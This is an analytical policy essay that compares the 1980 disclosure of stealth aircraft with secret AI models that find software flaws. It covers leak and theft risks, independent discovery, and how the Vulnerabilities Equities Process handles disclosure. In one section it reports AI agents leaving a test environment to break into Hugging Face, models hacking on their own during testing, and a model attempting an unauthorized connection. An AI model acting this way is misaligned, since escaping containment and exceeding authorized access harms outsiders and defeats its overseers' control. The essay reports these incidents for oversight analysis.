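The extra Soviet spending means different things depending on who should have decided about disclosure and what they were trying to protect.

Those who favored acknowledging stealth would welcome it if the Soviets spent the money on radars that still couldn't track the aircraft, especially if it would otherwise have gone to missiles aimed at American cities. Caspar Weinberger made a version of this argument in 1987, when he told Congress that the need to defend against American bombers had already cost the Soviets over $120 billion. Brown did not make this argument in 1980, though, so any money the Soviets wasted because of the press conference was a lucky side effect.

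Ellis would have counted the same spending as harm. Some of it might have produced a working radar, and Soviet designers would have learned something even from one that failed. His supporters can also point out that the United States could have made the Soviets spend money without giving up a secret, by building the B-1 openly. Whether the spending helped or hurt the United States depends on what the Soviets bought, which an annual growth rate doesn't show.

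People who wanted early confidential reporting would care more about who saw the forecast than about the total. If officials hoped to exhaust the Soviet economy, legislators should have been able to ask how the Soviets were likely to respond and how anyone would know. Those questions were difficult to answer even inside the government. According to Richelson, the CIA still needed 25 new clearances to carry out its planned analysis of stealth in March 1984, more than three years after Brown's announcement, so the people best placed to measure the announcement's effect on Moscow were still waiting for permission to learn about the aircraft.

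The argument for telling the public is that the spending should be judged on value for money. If the government wants to justify part of the B-2's price by the cost the bomber imposed on the Soviet Union, it should publish its estimate of that cost. It should also count what the United States spent to stay ahead of whatever the Soviets built in reply.

### Would revealing an AI lead deter a rival?

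Someone who reveals an AI lead may hope to deter a rival from attacking or to persuade it to give up the race. Deterrence is the more realistic hope.

A single hacking technique is a poor deterrent because revealing it lets the rival repair the flaw it exploits. A model that keeps finding new flaws is more like stealth in Green and Long's scheme, since a rival can't patch them all in advance. Its owner could reveal what the model does without making it useless, and a government considering a cyberattack might then worry more about retaliation. But the rival would have to believe the claim, and proving it with a real attack would reveal at least one flaw that the rival could then repair.

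Discouraging a rival from building its own model is much harder. The Soviets did not abandon stealth when they learned that the Americans were ahead. If the CIA was right, visible American interest made them try harder, and their factories, test ranges and economy held them back. A rival AI developer with enough computing power and good engineers would face fewer such obstacles. The lead may also be too short to discourage a rival. The America First Policy Institute estimates it at two months for undisclosed models.

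The United States also cannot count on exhausting China, its main rival, economically. Mahnken thinks the United States could afford to provoke expensive competitions with the Soviet Union, even when they cost America more, because the Soviet economy was much smaller. He argues that each competition with China would have to cost China much more than it cost the United States. An announcement that led China to build better AI could fall far short of that requirement, because China would be spending the money on a capability it wants anyway.

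So revealing a lead would probably speed up a capable rival's program more often than it would deter the rival. The effect would be small if the rival already assumed the lead existed, as Brown believed the Soviets did by late August 1980. But a government that wrongly fears a decisive secret breakthrough may rush its own program, and learning that the lead is smaller than it feared could give it a reason to slow down.

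## How long a secret capability stays secret

General Ellis's advice made sense only if the Air Force could hide the stealth bomber until it entered service. Brown thought the secret had already lasted about as long as it could. People who want to warn defenders privately need the secret to last until the repairs are finished, and people who want to tell the public give up less if the news would soon come out anyway. All of them rely on a guess about how long a secret lasts. A secret can end when someone who knows it talks, a rival steals it, or someone else makes the same discovery.

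### Leaks and the size of the circle

In testimony printed by the House Armed Services Committee, Perry recalled telling Brown in the summer of 1980 that the Pentagon had briefed many more people in its own offices, in Congress and among contractors, and that "further increases were in store". The program's funding had grown perhaps 100-fold, so it needed more engineers, accountants and votes in Congress. According to the Air Force Magazine transcript, Brown told reporters that it was inevitable that more people would know, and that he supposed leaks were inevitable too.

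In a simple model, n people know a secret and each has the same probability p of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks it that year is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an assumed p of 0.1 percent, the chance of a leak each year is about 4 percent if 40 people know the secret and about 63 percent if 1,000 do.

Over several years, the exponent becomes the total number of person-years. If 40 people know the secret for two years and 1,000 know it in the third, the total is 1,080 person-years and the chance of a leak is 66 percent. Multiplying the final 1,000 by three years would give 95 percent, which is far too high. This mistake is easy to make with a changing group, and *Correction* (Grimes 2016) fixes a related one in a published model of how conspiracies fail.

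That model also offers some evidence about p. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated p from three exposed secrets, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The last column below applies the simple formula to those estimates.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year | Yearly leak chance with 1,000 people |
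|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's PRISM internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% | 0.4% |
| Tuskegee syphilis experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% | 0.4% |
| Flawed FBI forensic tests | 500 | 6 | 0.025% | 22% |

All three estimates are below 0.1 percent, but Grimes meant them as lower bounds. The PRISM figure counts the entire staff of the NSA, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program, so it understates how likely each person who knew was to leak. But Grimes could use only secrets that came out, which biases the estimates upward. The true value of p could easily be ten times higher or lower than 0.1 percent. With 1,000 people, a secret would last a decade at the low end of that range and a few weeks at the high end.

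Access lists can be long even for very sensitive programs. In March 1960 the CIA's *CORONA Clearances* (1960) listed 364 people in the Washington area alone who had been briefed on CORONA, a spy satellite project. If each of them had a 0.1 percent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would have been about 31 percent.

The F-117 is a harder test. About 2,500 people worked at its base, and the Air Force hid the aircraft for five years after it became operational. If all of them knew the secret, that is 12,500 person-years, which makes a leak practically certain if p is 0.1 percent and only about 5 percent likely at Grimes's lowest estimate. Whether the secret leaked depends on what counts as a leak. Reporters knew that there was a stealth fighter, but nobody published its true shape. p differs from fact to fact, because the aircraft's existence is much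 easier to let slip in conversation than the angle of a wing edge.

Classified documents can also go missing. In 1986 the Pentagon withheld payments from Lockheed after the company lost track of 1,400 of them on a project believed to be the stealth fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Data Loss Brings Halt in Lockheed Funds*. Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's research chief, called the loss a "near disaster".

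### When people do not leak independently

The leaks of 1980 fit the model badly. The first came no more than about two months after Perry's briefings on Capitol Hill. If 100 people each have a 0.1 percent chance of leaking per year, the chance of a leak that soon is under 2 percent. Perhaps people in the middle of a fight over bombers are much more likely to talk than that rate implies, or perhaps one of the thousands of workers talked instead, or an official approved the story.

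If an official approved the disclosure, the formula doesn't apply. It multiplies probabilities because it assumes that each of n people decides separately whether to keep the secret, but a single official can decide to release it. The chance of that depends on what the official has to gain, not on how many people have access. Perry's briefing of Schemmer was a disclosure of this kind. Nobody has established whether the earlier August stories were too, so they can't be used to estimate how discreet Pentagon staff were.

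One leak also makes others more likely, as Perry had feared, because people who would never reveal a secret may discuss one that is already in the newspaper. The risk can therefore stay low for years and then become very high for a few weeks, especially before an election or a budget vote, which a yearly average would not show.

An accident can also expose a secret, however few people know it. In March 2026 a reporter found that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a public data store, including a draft announcement of its new model, Claude Mythos. The company's blog software made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*. The draft described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic blamed human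 error and confirmed that it was testing a model with major advances in cybersecurity. Days later it accidentally released the source code of its programming tool Claude Code, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*.

Anthropic gave its staff access to the first version of Mythos Preview on February 24, according to the model's system card, so the secret lasted 30 days. The company had planned to reveal the model itself within weeks. Restricting the model to fewer employees would not have helped, because one wrong setting exposed the draft to everyone.

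### Theft

Leaks usually appear in the press, so the owner of a secret learns about them, but a thief tries to keep the owner from ever finding out about the theft.

William Holden Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft in California, was short of money after a divorce. In late 1977 or early 1978 he became friends with a neighbor, Marian Zacharski, a Polish spy who worked for a Polish-owned machinery company. Newsweek's *Poland's Man in Playa Del Ray* (1981) reports that Zacharski first paid him $5,000 for unclassified documents. After a second payment of $7,000, Bell realized that he had compromised himself and would have to supply secret documents. He photographed them with a special film camera and delivered the film to Polish agents, mostly in Europe, for a total of about $110,000.

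The FBI knew by early 1979 that someone was passing classified radar documents from Hughes to Polish agents, but it took more than two years to stop him. It confronted Bell on June 23, 1981, after a tip from a "sensitive source". He confessed at once and wore a recording device to a last meeting with Zacharski.

In April 1982, the public learned what Bell had sold. In a report reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), the CIA counted more than 20 highly classified reports, including one on the "quiet radar system" for the B-1 and stealth bombers. A stealth bomber needs a radar that doesn't give the aircraft away when it transmits. The CIA thought the material had probably reached the Soviets and would save them and Poland hundreds of millions of dollars in research. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Convicted Spy Gave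 Polish Agent Details of Stealth, B1 Bombers and F15* (1982), Bell received up to eight years in prison and Zacharski received life.

It isn't clear whether Bell handed over the stealth report before or after Brown's press conference. If it was before, Soviet intelligence may have had a classified document about the stealth bomber while Ellis was asking for the Post's story to be discredited. There were also limits to what one thief could take. Bell could sell information about a radar his company was working on, but he had no reason to know how to shape the aircraft that would carry it.

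In the second case, nothing reached the Soviet Union. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at Northrop who was in debt, telephoned Soviet officials in San Francisco and Washington to offer documents on the stealth bomber. The FBI intercepted the calls and sent agents who posed as Soviets. The New York Times' *Engineer Enters Guilty Plea to Two Counts of Espionage* (1985) reports that the agents gave him $25,000, promised him another $30,000, and arrested him in December 1984. Cavanagh told the judge that the documents would have helped the Soviets without injuring the United States.

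Brown's announcement may have made theft more likely. Newsweek reported in July 1981 that the Soviets had made the stealth bomber their next major espionage target. But even a program never mentioned in public would have been exposed to Soviet bloc espionage. Zacharski had recruited Bell well before August 1980, and the CIA report described several thousand Soviet bloc officers collecting Western technology. Soviet aircraft designers could "order" documents on Western aircraft and receive them within a few months.

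Two arrests aren't enough to estimate a yearly rate of theft, because nobody knows how many thieves the FBI missed. They do suggest that officials should not treat silence in the press as evidence that a rival still doesn't know the secret. Once the rival has the secret, continuing to hide it mainly keeps it from allies, legislators and the people who could have defended themselves.

### Independent discovery

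Even if a secret is never leaked or stolen, other people can discover it independently. The best-documented example is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient's private key will decrypt it.

Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography in secret. An O'Reilly textbook dates James Ellis's internal paper on the idea to 1970, Clifford Cocks's to 1973 and Malcolm Williamson's first to 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working openly in the United States, published the idea in 1976 without knowing about the British work. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* also credits that work to GCHQ. According to The Aperiodical, Cocks had essentially found RSA,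 the best-known public-key method, four years before its inventors announced it.

GCHQ began publishing its papers on public-key cryptography only in December 1997. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* remarks on how closely the secret research had paralleled the academic work. The technique had been public for about two decades by then, so the secrecy during that time hid only who had been first.

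GCHQ gained little from its lead. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier points out that the first military device to use public-key cryptography appeared in the 1980s, long after academics had published the method. He adds that outsiders still didn't know whether the NSA had made a third, independent discovery of it.

Independent discovery has a slightly different formula. If the rate r at which someone else might find the capability is constant, the chance that someone has found it after time t is 1 − e^(−rt), and the average wait is 1/r. At an assumed 10 percent a month, the chance after six months is about 45 percent and the average wait is 10 months. At 2 percent a month, the chance is about 11 percent and the average wait is 50 months. The four years between Cocks's work and the announcement of RSA are close to the average wait at the slower rate, although a single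 case isn't enough to estimate the rate reliably.

Software flaws give a little more data. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) cites earlier research that put rediscovery at between 1 and 9 percent, and a later estimate that it happens more often. These figures are shares of flaws that a second person also found, so the formula can't use them directly as monthly rates. They also come from a time when people did most of the searching.

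An AI model can make r jump. A new attack may be out of every rival's reach until one of them trains a good enough model, after which anyone who has that model and thinks to ask can find it. This seems to have happened with the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis said that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. It had stood for about 25 years, so anyone estimating r from that period would have put it near zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates its internal model's discovery of the core algorithm to October 16, and OpenAI released its own refutation on October 26. OpenAI's date is a release date, so the discoveries may have been more or less than ten days apart.

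This, together with the cryptographic weaknesses that the same two companies found separately, is good evidence that leading laboratories can reach the same result at about the same time. It is weaker evidence about how often they do, because coincidences like these make the news and a discovery that only one laboratory has made and kept quiet would not.

An experiment on Mythos Preview's published bug discoveries had more modest results. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three other models files containing six of the bugs, from systems such as FreeBSD and Linux, without saying what was wrong. Each model had three attempts at each bug. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found two of the six, one of them on every attempt. It also came across a third while looking for a different bug in the same file. A Claude model found one bug on one attempt, and the open-weight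 model Kimi K2 found none.

The test made the task easier by pointing the model to the right file, which is a large part of the work, but it also allowed far fewer attempts than Anthropic had used. It showed that a competitor's public model could repeat some of the discoveries about a month after Anthropic announced them, given a hint about where to look. An announcement that names the affected software provides part of that hint.

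### How long AI developers stay ahead

The time a company uses a model privately is the easiest figure to find. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it on April 7, 2026. Two models from two companies are only weak evidence of a trend toward shorter secrecy. Companies also sometimes announce a model before releasing it. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later, so in between, outsiders knew about the model but couldn't use it.

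The America First Policy Institute estimates that private models are two months ahead of public ones, but doesn't explain how it reached that figure. It thinks the gap is probably widening now that companies give some new models only to selected partners. Outsiders can't easily check either claim. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that the capabilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially hard to assess, which also makes it hard to say how much damage a thief could do with one.

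Companies may soon have more reason to keep models to themselves. Maheshwari and colleagues think they may hesitate to release a model that speeds up AI research, because competitors would use it too. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected laboratories to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. Participants also named pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. A company could relieve some of these pressures by selling a weaker version and keeping the full one internal.

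Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, set an outer limit on how long a capability can stay secret. The best of them are some months behind the leading closed models, and once one with a dangerous capability is released, its developer can't withdraw it. Kimi K2's failure in David and Gervais's test doesn't measure this lag, because they used a version from July 2025, well before Mythos existed.

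If rivals are steadily two months behind, the chance that they have the capability stays low for most of the two months and then rises steeply. A constant monthly rate is therefore the wrong model, and the developer has something closer to a deadline. Waiting for signs that a rival is close would be a mistake, because by then only days might be left.

### Which figures would change the date

The three risks can be added together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people at a company know about a capability and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of leaking it, that the monthly rate of theft is 1 percent, and that the monthly rate of independent discovery is 10 percent. After six months, there is a 53 percent chance that at least one of these has happened. Halving the number of people who know lowers that chance only to 51 percent, while halving the rate of independent discovery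 lowers it to 37 percent.

A program like stealth, with large factories and few capable rivals, gives the opposite result. If 1,000 people know the secret and the discovery rate is 0.5 percent a month, the chance that the secret is out after six months is 45 percent. Halving the number of people who know lowers that chance to 29 percent. Perry was right to watch how many people he briefed. An AI developer with close competitors should put more effort into finding out how close those competitors are.

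The time needed for repairs matters just as much. At a discovery rate of 10 percent a month, if defenders need three months for repairs and the developer tells them immediately, there is a 26 percent chance that a rival will discover the capability before they finish. If the developer waits three months to tell them, the chance is 45 percent. Early warning is therefore most valuable when rivals are close, provided that defenders can act on it. If they can do nothing for a year, warning them lets more people know the secret without protecting anyone during that year.

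If each person briefed has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the secret in a year, briefing eight members of Congress adds less than 1 percent a year to the risk of a leak. Briefing ten people at each of 150 companies adds about 12 percent in the first month and 31 percent over three months. A developer who warns defenders that widely should have a public statement ready from the first day and expect to use it sooner than planned.

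*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) estimates how much a head start helps by modeling a defender and an attacker. It compares giving both the newest AI model with giving it to the defender first, which leaves the attacker one generation behind. With settings based on real models up to Mythos Preview, the head start cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26 and reduced the defender's losses by more than a quarter. The benefit came from the gap between the two sides' models and did not depend on how capable the newest one was. By that reasoning, a private preview stops being useful once attackers have an equally good model, even if the preview still has months to run.

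Officials could estimate the discovery rate much better if they knew when each laboratory first reached a capability. Companies have reasons to hide those dates from rivals, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptographic findings. No single company can learn the usual gap between laboratories from its own records, but a government that received the dates in confidence from several companies could work out whether it was two weeks or six months.

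## How far AI capabilities resemble stealth aircraft

Stealth technology endangered only the rival it was aimed at, but a secret AI model that finds software flaws can also leave its own country exposed, because people there use the same software. This difference is the main reason to be careful about applying the lessons of 1980 to AI, though it matters more for some AI capabilities than for others.

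### Who can repair the weakness

Only the Soviets could repair the weakness that stealth exploited. With software, the company that wrote the program usually has to repair a flaw, and its customers then have to install the patch. Merely learning that a flaw exists can help the company fix it. Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, discusses a version of the phone-cracking tool GrayKey that can stop an iPhone from automatically deleting certain data. He presumes that Apple's engineers can find and fix the flaw now that they know it exists, and adds that AI is very good at this. Brown's announcement gave Soviet engineers no comparable shortcut, since they would still have had to design and build new radars.

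The AI model can also do part of the repair work. Microsoft used Claude Mythos Preview to search its own code, and in April 2026 the model found 90 "critical" bugs and 141 "important" ones in SharePoint, its collaboration software. In May, a manager told engineers that the model was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them, according to a ProPublica story on Techdirt's *vulnerabilities* page. Microsoft's September update fixed roughly 972 flaws, which Schneier calls a record.

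The government also needs help finding flaws in its systems. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that testing with Mythos exposed flaws in the government's secret systems. An agency that hid such a model from the rest of the government would leave those flaws for someone else to find.

Telling everyone at once is still risky, because attackers may act faster than defenders. In a November letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026), senators warned that testing and installing available patches across connected systems can take weeks or months. Their example was PHP, software behind millions of websites. AI had found serious, decades-old flaws in it, and governments and companies shut down their websites to patch them.

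### Copying, civilian uses and ownership

An AI model is much easier to copy than an aircraft, since a thief needs only its files and enough computing power to run them. In May 2026, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Google confirmed that attackers had used an AI model to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw that let them bypass two-factor authentication, the first documented case of its kind.

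The newsletter also reports reasons to doubt that Mythos was as far ahead as people thought. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and concluded that its results were no more advanced than those of existing tools. The company Rival Security found that one of Mythos's celebrated discoveries was a known flaw that had been in its training data. Microsoft's experience suggests that the model was better than existing tools on at least some code. But if Stenberg is right about programs like curl, keeping the model secret would have protected them very little, because attackers could have found the same flaws with other tools.

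Stealth had almost no civilian use, so keeping the F-117 secret denied taxpayers the chance to object to its cost but didn't deprive them of a service. A model that finds software flaws is different because it is "dual-use". O'Brien and colleagues point out that some people use this term for things with both commercial and military applications, and others for things that can do both good and harm. Such a model fits both definitions. The White House order of June 2026 tells the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including "covered frontier models" where appropriate. While a model that finds software flaws stays secret, a hospital can't use it to check its own systems.

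Ownership differs too. The F-117s belonged to the Air Force, and Lockheed couldn't sell one to another customer or announce it to attract investors. Private companies own the leading AI models and make money by selling access, so the government can't assume it controls when a capability becomes public, or even that it can keep using it. In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The White House could have grounded the F-117 as well, but the Air Force would still have had the aircraft.

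### When the system itself does harm

Secret aircraft can endanger people on the ground, as when an F-117 crashed near Bakersfield in 1986. But an F-117 flew only where a pilot took it, while AI agents can do things their developers didn't ask for. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies after frontier models carried out hacks on their own during testing.

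Testing an AI agent may be enough to harm an outsider, who then has to investigate a break-in without knowing that the model exists. Ellis's policy of saying nothing until the capability is in use doesn't deal with this risk. He could assume that the stealth bomber wouldn't harm the Soviets until the United States decided to attack them.

The risk is a good reason to tell overseers about a model even when no one else has anything to repair. Overseers may also need detailed records to judge what happened. The senators' letter mentions a test in which researchers at the AI company Cohere saw a Chinese-developed Qwen model try to connect to a server in China without authorization. The senators accepted that this didn't establish deliberate malicious behavior. An official who reads only that a model "attempted an unauthorized connection" can't tell whether it was an attack or a badly configured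 program.

### Cyber, biological and battlefield capabilities

Cyber capabilities resemble stealth least, because the public's own defenders can usually repair the weaknesses they exploit. Repair times vary widely. In 2025 organizations took an average of about 55 days to fix serious flaws in applications and the interfaces between them, according to Edgescan's *What the 2026 Vulnerability Statistics Report Tells Us*. Edgescan sells security services, and some repairs may have taken much longer than the average. Replacing a cryptographic algorithm takes far longer, because it is built into so many products.

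With biological capabilities, defenders may have no quick fix. O'Brien and colleagues imagine improvements to an open-source biological design tool that give its users meaningful help in designing pathogens. In their scenario, confidential reports let governments track the tool's progress and gradually develop countermeasures. This takes time because no update can make people immune to a new pathogen, and a vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and distributed. Publishing the method would help an attacker on the first day, but a vaccine developer perhaps a year later.

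So the argument for telling the public about software flaws mostly does not apply to methods of making a pathogen more dangerous. Officials could still tell the public that AI tools are making such work easier, which legislators would need to know before funding better defenses. The dangerous details should go only to people who can use them to reduce the risk.

A battlefield capability is the closest match to stealth. If a country's AI can plan air attacks that get past a particular rival's defenses, the rival would have to repair the weakness, and the AI's owner would want the repair to take as long as possible. Green and Long's argument about when to reveal a secret capability then applies fairly directly. Stealth was worth revealing partly because the Soviets couldn't quickly replace their radars. But if the AI relies on predictable habits in how the rival moves its missile batteries,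 the rival might only have to change its orders. The capability would then be more like Canopy Wing, which the Americans kept secret because it was easy to counter.

A model may belong in more than one of these groups. A military AI that disables a rival's missile batteries through a flaw in commercial software is a battlefield capability, but American companies may use the same software. If they do, the flaw needs to be handled as a cyber capability, regardless of how the military labels the program.

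### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw it has found so that the flaw can be fixed, or keep it secret for hacking. ("Equities" here means the interests that different agencies have at stake.) The process is a closer precedent than stealth for AI that finds software flaws, because such flaws endanger Americans as well as the people the government wants to spy on.

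The idea for the process came partly from the NSA's own hackers, who thought some flaws were so dangerous that they wanted to tell the companies responsible (Healey and Daniel, *After the Flood*, 2026). The government created the process in 2010 and kept its existence classified until 2014. That year Bloomberg reported that the NSA had spent at least two years secretly exploiting Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that websites use for encryption. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied the report and revealed the process to show that the government would have disclosed such a flaw.

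The review board includes the NSA, the CIA, Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State and Energy, among others. Zetter, in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, explains how it works:

- An agency that finds an unknown flaw describes it to the board's secretariat and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
- The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five days to say how either choice would affect their work.
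- If the agencies can't agree, the board votes.
- If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to do it.
- If the decision is to withhold, the board reconsiders every year. It has one business day to reconsider if the government learns that criminals or a foreign adversary are exploiting the flaw.

The board can also tell only selected recipients about the flaw or limit how the government uses it. A 2017 charter makes the National Security Council responsible for oversight and favors disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The board has to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the public. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zetter that even Microsoft struggles to estimate such risks, because it can't easily tell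 how many other companies have built a piece of its code into medical devices or banking machines.

Agencies don't have to submit a flaw to the board if they bought it under a nondisclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding, although they must tell the board's chair about it. The first exemption could become important for AI because the June order lets developers attach nondisclosure terms when they give the government access to a model. An agency that used the model to find a flaw would not have bought the flaw, so it should probably have to submit it. It would be better to put that requirement in writing before an agency that wants to keep a flaw secret argues otherwise.

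Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zetter that from 2010 to 2013 the NSA internally reviewed the flaws it held and the wider process wasn't really working. Officials later said the government disclosed more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviewed, but they didn't give the underlying numbers.

The public has figures only for fiscal 2023, when the government disclosed 39 flaws, 29 of them new submissions and 10 withheld in earlier years, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. If those 39 were at least 90 percent of the flaws reviewed that year, the board withheld no more than about four. But nobody outside the government knows whether that percentage held in 2023, and it wouldn't include the exempt flaws anyway. The law also requires the office to report how many of the disclosed flaws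 it knows have been patched. The office replied that the intelligence agencies don't collect that information, which is a serious omission in a process meant to get flaws repaired.

The process still appears to be in force. Healey and Daniel treated it as the current US procedure in September 2026 and called for changes to handle the large number of flaws found by AI. But most of it is policy, which a president can change without Congress. Healey told Zetter that he could easily imagine the Trump administration changing the default from disclosing flaws to keeping them secret. The law, as published on GovInfo, requires intelligence agencies to tell the congressional intelligence committees within 30 days of any significant change in how they decide which flaws to submit, but that report may have a classified annex, so the default could change without the public learning about it.

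Even a well-run board would struggle with the number of flaws AI can find. The government disclosed 39 in a year, while Mythos found 231 serious ones in one Microsoft product in a month. Agencies can't meet about each one. A workable rule might be to send every flaw a model finds to the vendor automatically, unless an agency asks to keep a particular flaw secret and gives its reasons.

Agencies might ask more often as AI spreads. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, reports that faster discovery of software flaws could leave government hackers with fewer secret ones to use. Agencies might then become more protective of the flaws they have left, but they should become less so, because a flaw that others will soon find is worth less to a spy and more dangerous to everyone else.

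### How long others could exploit a flaw

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the speed of discovery matters. Suppose a government's secret AI system can exploit a flaw in common software. Defenders need six months to repair the flaw once they know about it, and other people discover it at a constant rate of 10 percent a month.

Adding up the chance of independent discovery by month t, 1 − e^(−rt), over every moment from now until month T gives the expected number of months in which others could exploit the flaw:

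∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−rt)) dt = T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r

If the government says nothing for two years, T is 24 and the answer is 24 − (1 − e^(−2.4))/0.1, or about 14.9 months. If it tells defenders privately on the first day, the danger ends after six months, so T is 6 and the answer is 6 − (1 − e^(−0.6))/0.1, or about 1.5 months. If it publishes everything immediately, attackers can use the flaw for the full six months it takes to repair.

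The government could also give defenders the details and tell the public only that a flaw exists, roughly as the NSA did with cryptography in December 2026. The table is based on the assumption that doing so triples the rate at which others discover the flaw.

| Policy | Exposure at 10% a month | Exposure at 2% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Silence for two years | 14.9 months | 4.9 months |
| Confidential notice | 1.5 months | 0.3 months |
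| Confidential notice plus public acknowledgement | 3.2 months | 1.0 month |
| Immediate full publication | 6 months | 6 months |

Confidential notice works best at both rates. Publication is better than silence at 10 percent a month, worse at 2 percent, and equal at about 2.5 percent. Acknowledgement looks worse than notice alone, but it may persuade defenders to make repairs faster. If it halved the repair time to three months, exposure at the higher rate would fall to 1.0 month, less than with notice alone.

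A 2017 study by RAND, a research organization, offers some evidence about which rate is realistic. Zetter cites its finding that one set of flaws, which a seller had made available to the US government, generally lasted seven years or more before someone reported them or the vendor removed them by accident. An average wait of seven years corresponds to a rate of about 1.2 percent a month. That figure leaves out anyone who found a flaw and secretly used it, so the true rate of discovery was probably higher. It also dates from before AI did much of the searching. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The 2 percent column may therefore be a fair guide to the past, and the 10 percent column a better guess for flaws that the next generation of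 models can find.

The two-year limit makes silence look better than it is. Even at the lower rate, five years of silence means about 25 months of exposure. At that rate, publication is better if the silence would otherwise last more than about 27 months. An agency that says it will keep a flaw for "a couple of years" should have to explain what will happen after that.

On the other hand, the calculation favors publication too much, because it counts a month in which one foreign spy agency knows of the flaw the same as a month in which every criminal does. If each month after publication did three times as much harm, the six months would count as 18, and silence would be better than publication at either rate. The calculation also leaves out any gain to the government from using the flaw. At 10 percent a month, an agency that prefers silence to confidential notice would have to show that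 this gain outweighs 13 extra months of exposure.

### Leaks, slow repairs and weaknesses nobody can fix

Defenders who are told of the flaw may leak it. Briefing 1,500 people, each with the same 0.1 percent yearly chance of leaking as before, adds about 12.5 percent a month to the rate at which attackers learn of the flaw. Exposure under confidential notice rises from 1.5 months to 2.7 at the higher discovery rate, and from 0.3 to 2.0 at the lower one. Notice is still the best policy. Even a leak on the first day would make it no worse than immediate publication, since repairs would already have started. At the lower discovery rate, notice would be worse than silence only if defenders kept the secret for just a month or so on average.

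The patch itself is a bigger problem than leaks because attackers can compare the old code with the new, work out what the vendor fixed, and attack customers who haven't installed the update. If the vendor spends two months writing a patch in secret and customers take another four to install it, exposure at 10 percent a month is about 4.2 months, much closer to the exposure from publication than to the 1.5 months in the table. Most of the benefit of confidential notice depends on how quickly customers install the patch.

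The federal clearinghouse could help here, since one of its jobs is to decide which patches matter most. The administration launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, experts told Geller (2026) that the government's promises about it were overblown, but that it could help organizations choose what to patch first. Foreign users of the same software need the patches too. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Schneier (2026) quotes a description of an article arguing that disclosure must become a coordinated international effort.

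Whether publication is better than silence depends on how long the repair takes. If it takes 18 months, as it might for a cryptographic algorithm, publication exposes people for 18 months, which is worse than two years of silence even when others discover the flaw at 10 percent a month. At that rate, confidential notice exposes people for 9.7 months. If the repair takes 55 days, Edgescan's average, publication exposes people for only 1.8 months and is better than silence at either discovery rate. So a government that wants to publish more flaws safely should first help people patch faster.

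If nobody can repair the weakness, telling more people only increases the danger. Over two years at the higher discovery rate, silence gives 14.9 months of exposure, notice to 1,500 people gives 19.6 months, and publication gives the full 24. Some biological capabilities may exploit weaknesses that nobody can repair for years at a time. It would then make sense to tell only people who can limit the damage in another way, such as a company making DNA to order that could refuse to make a dangerous sequence.
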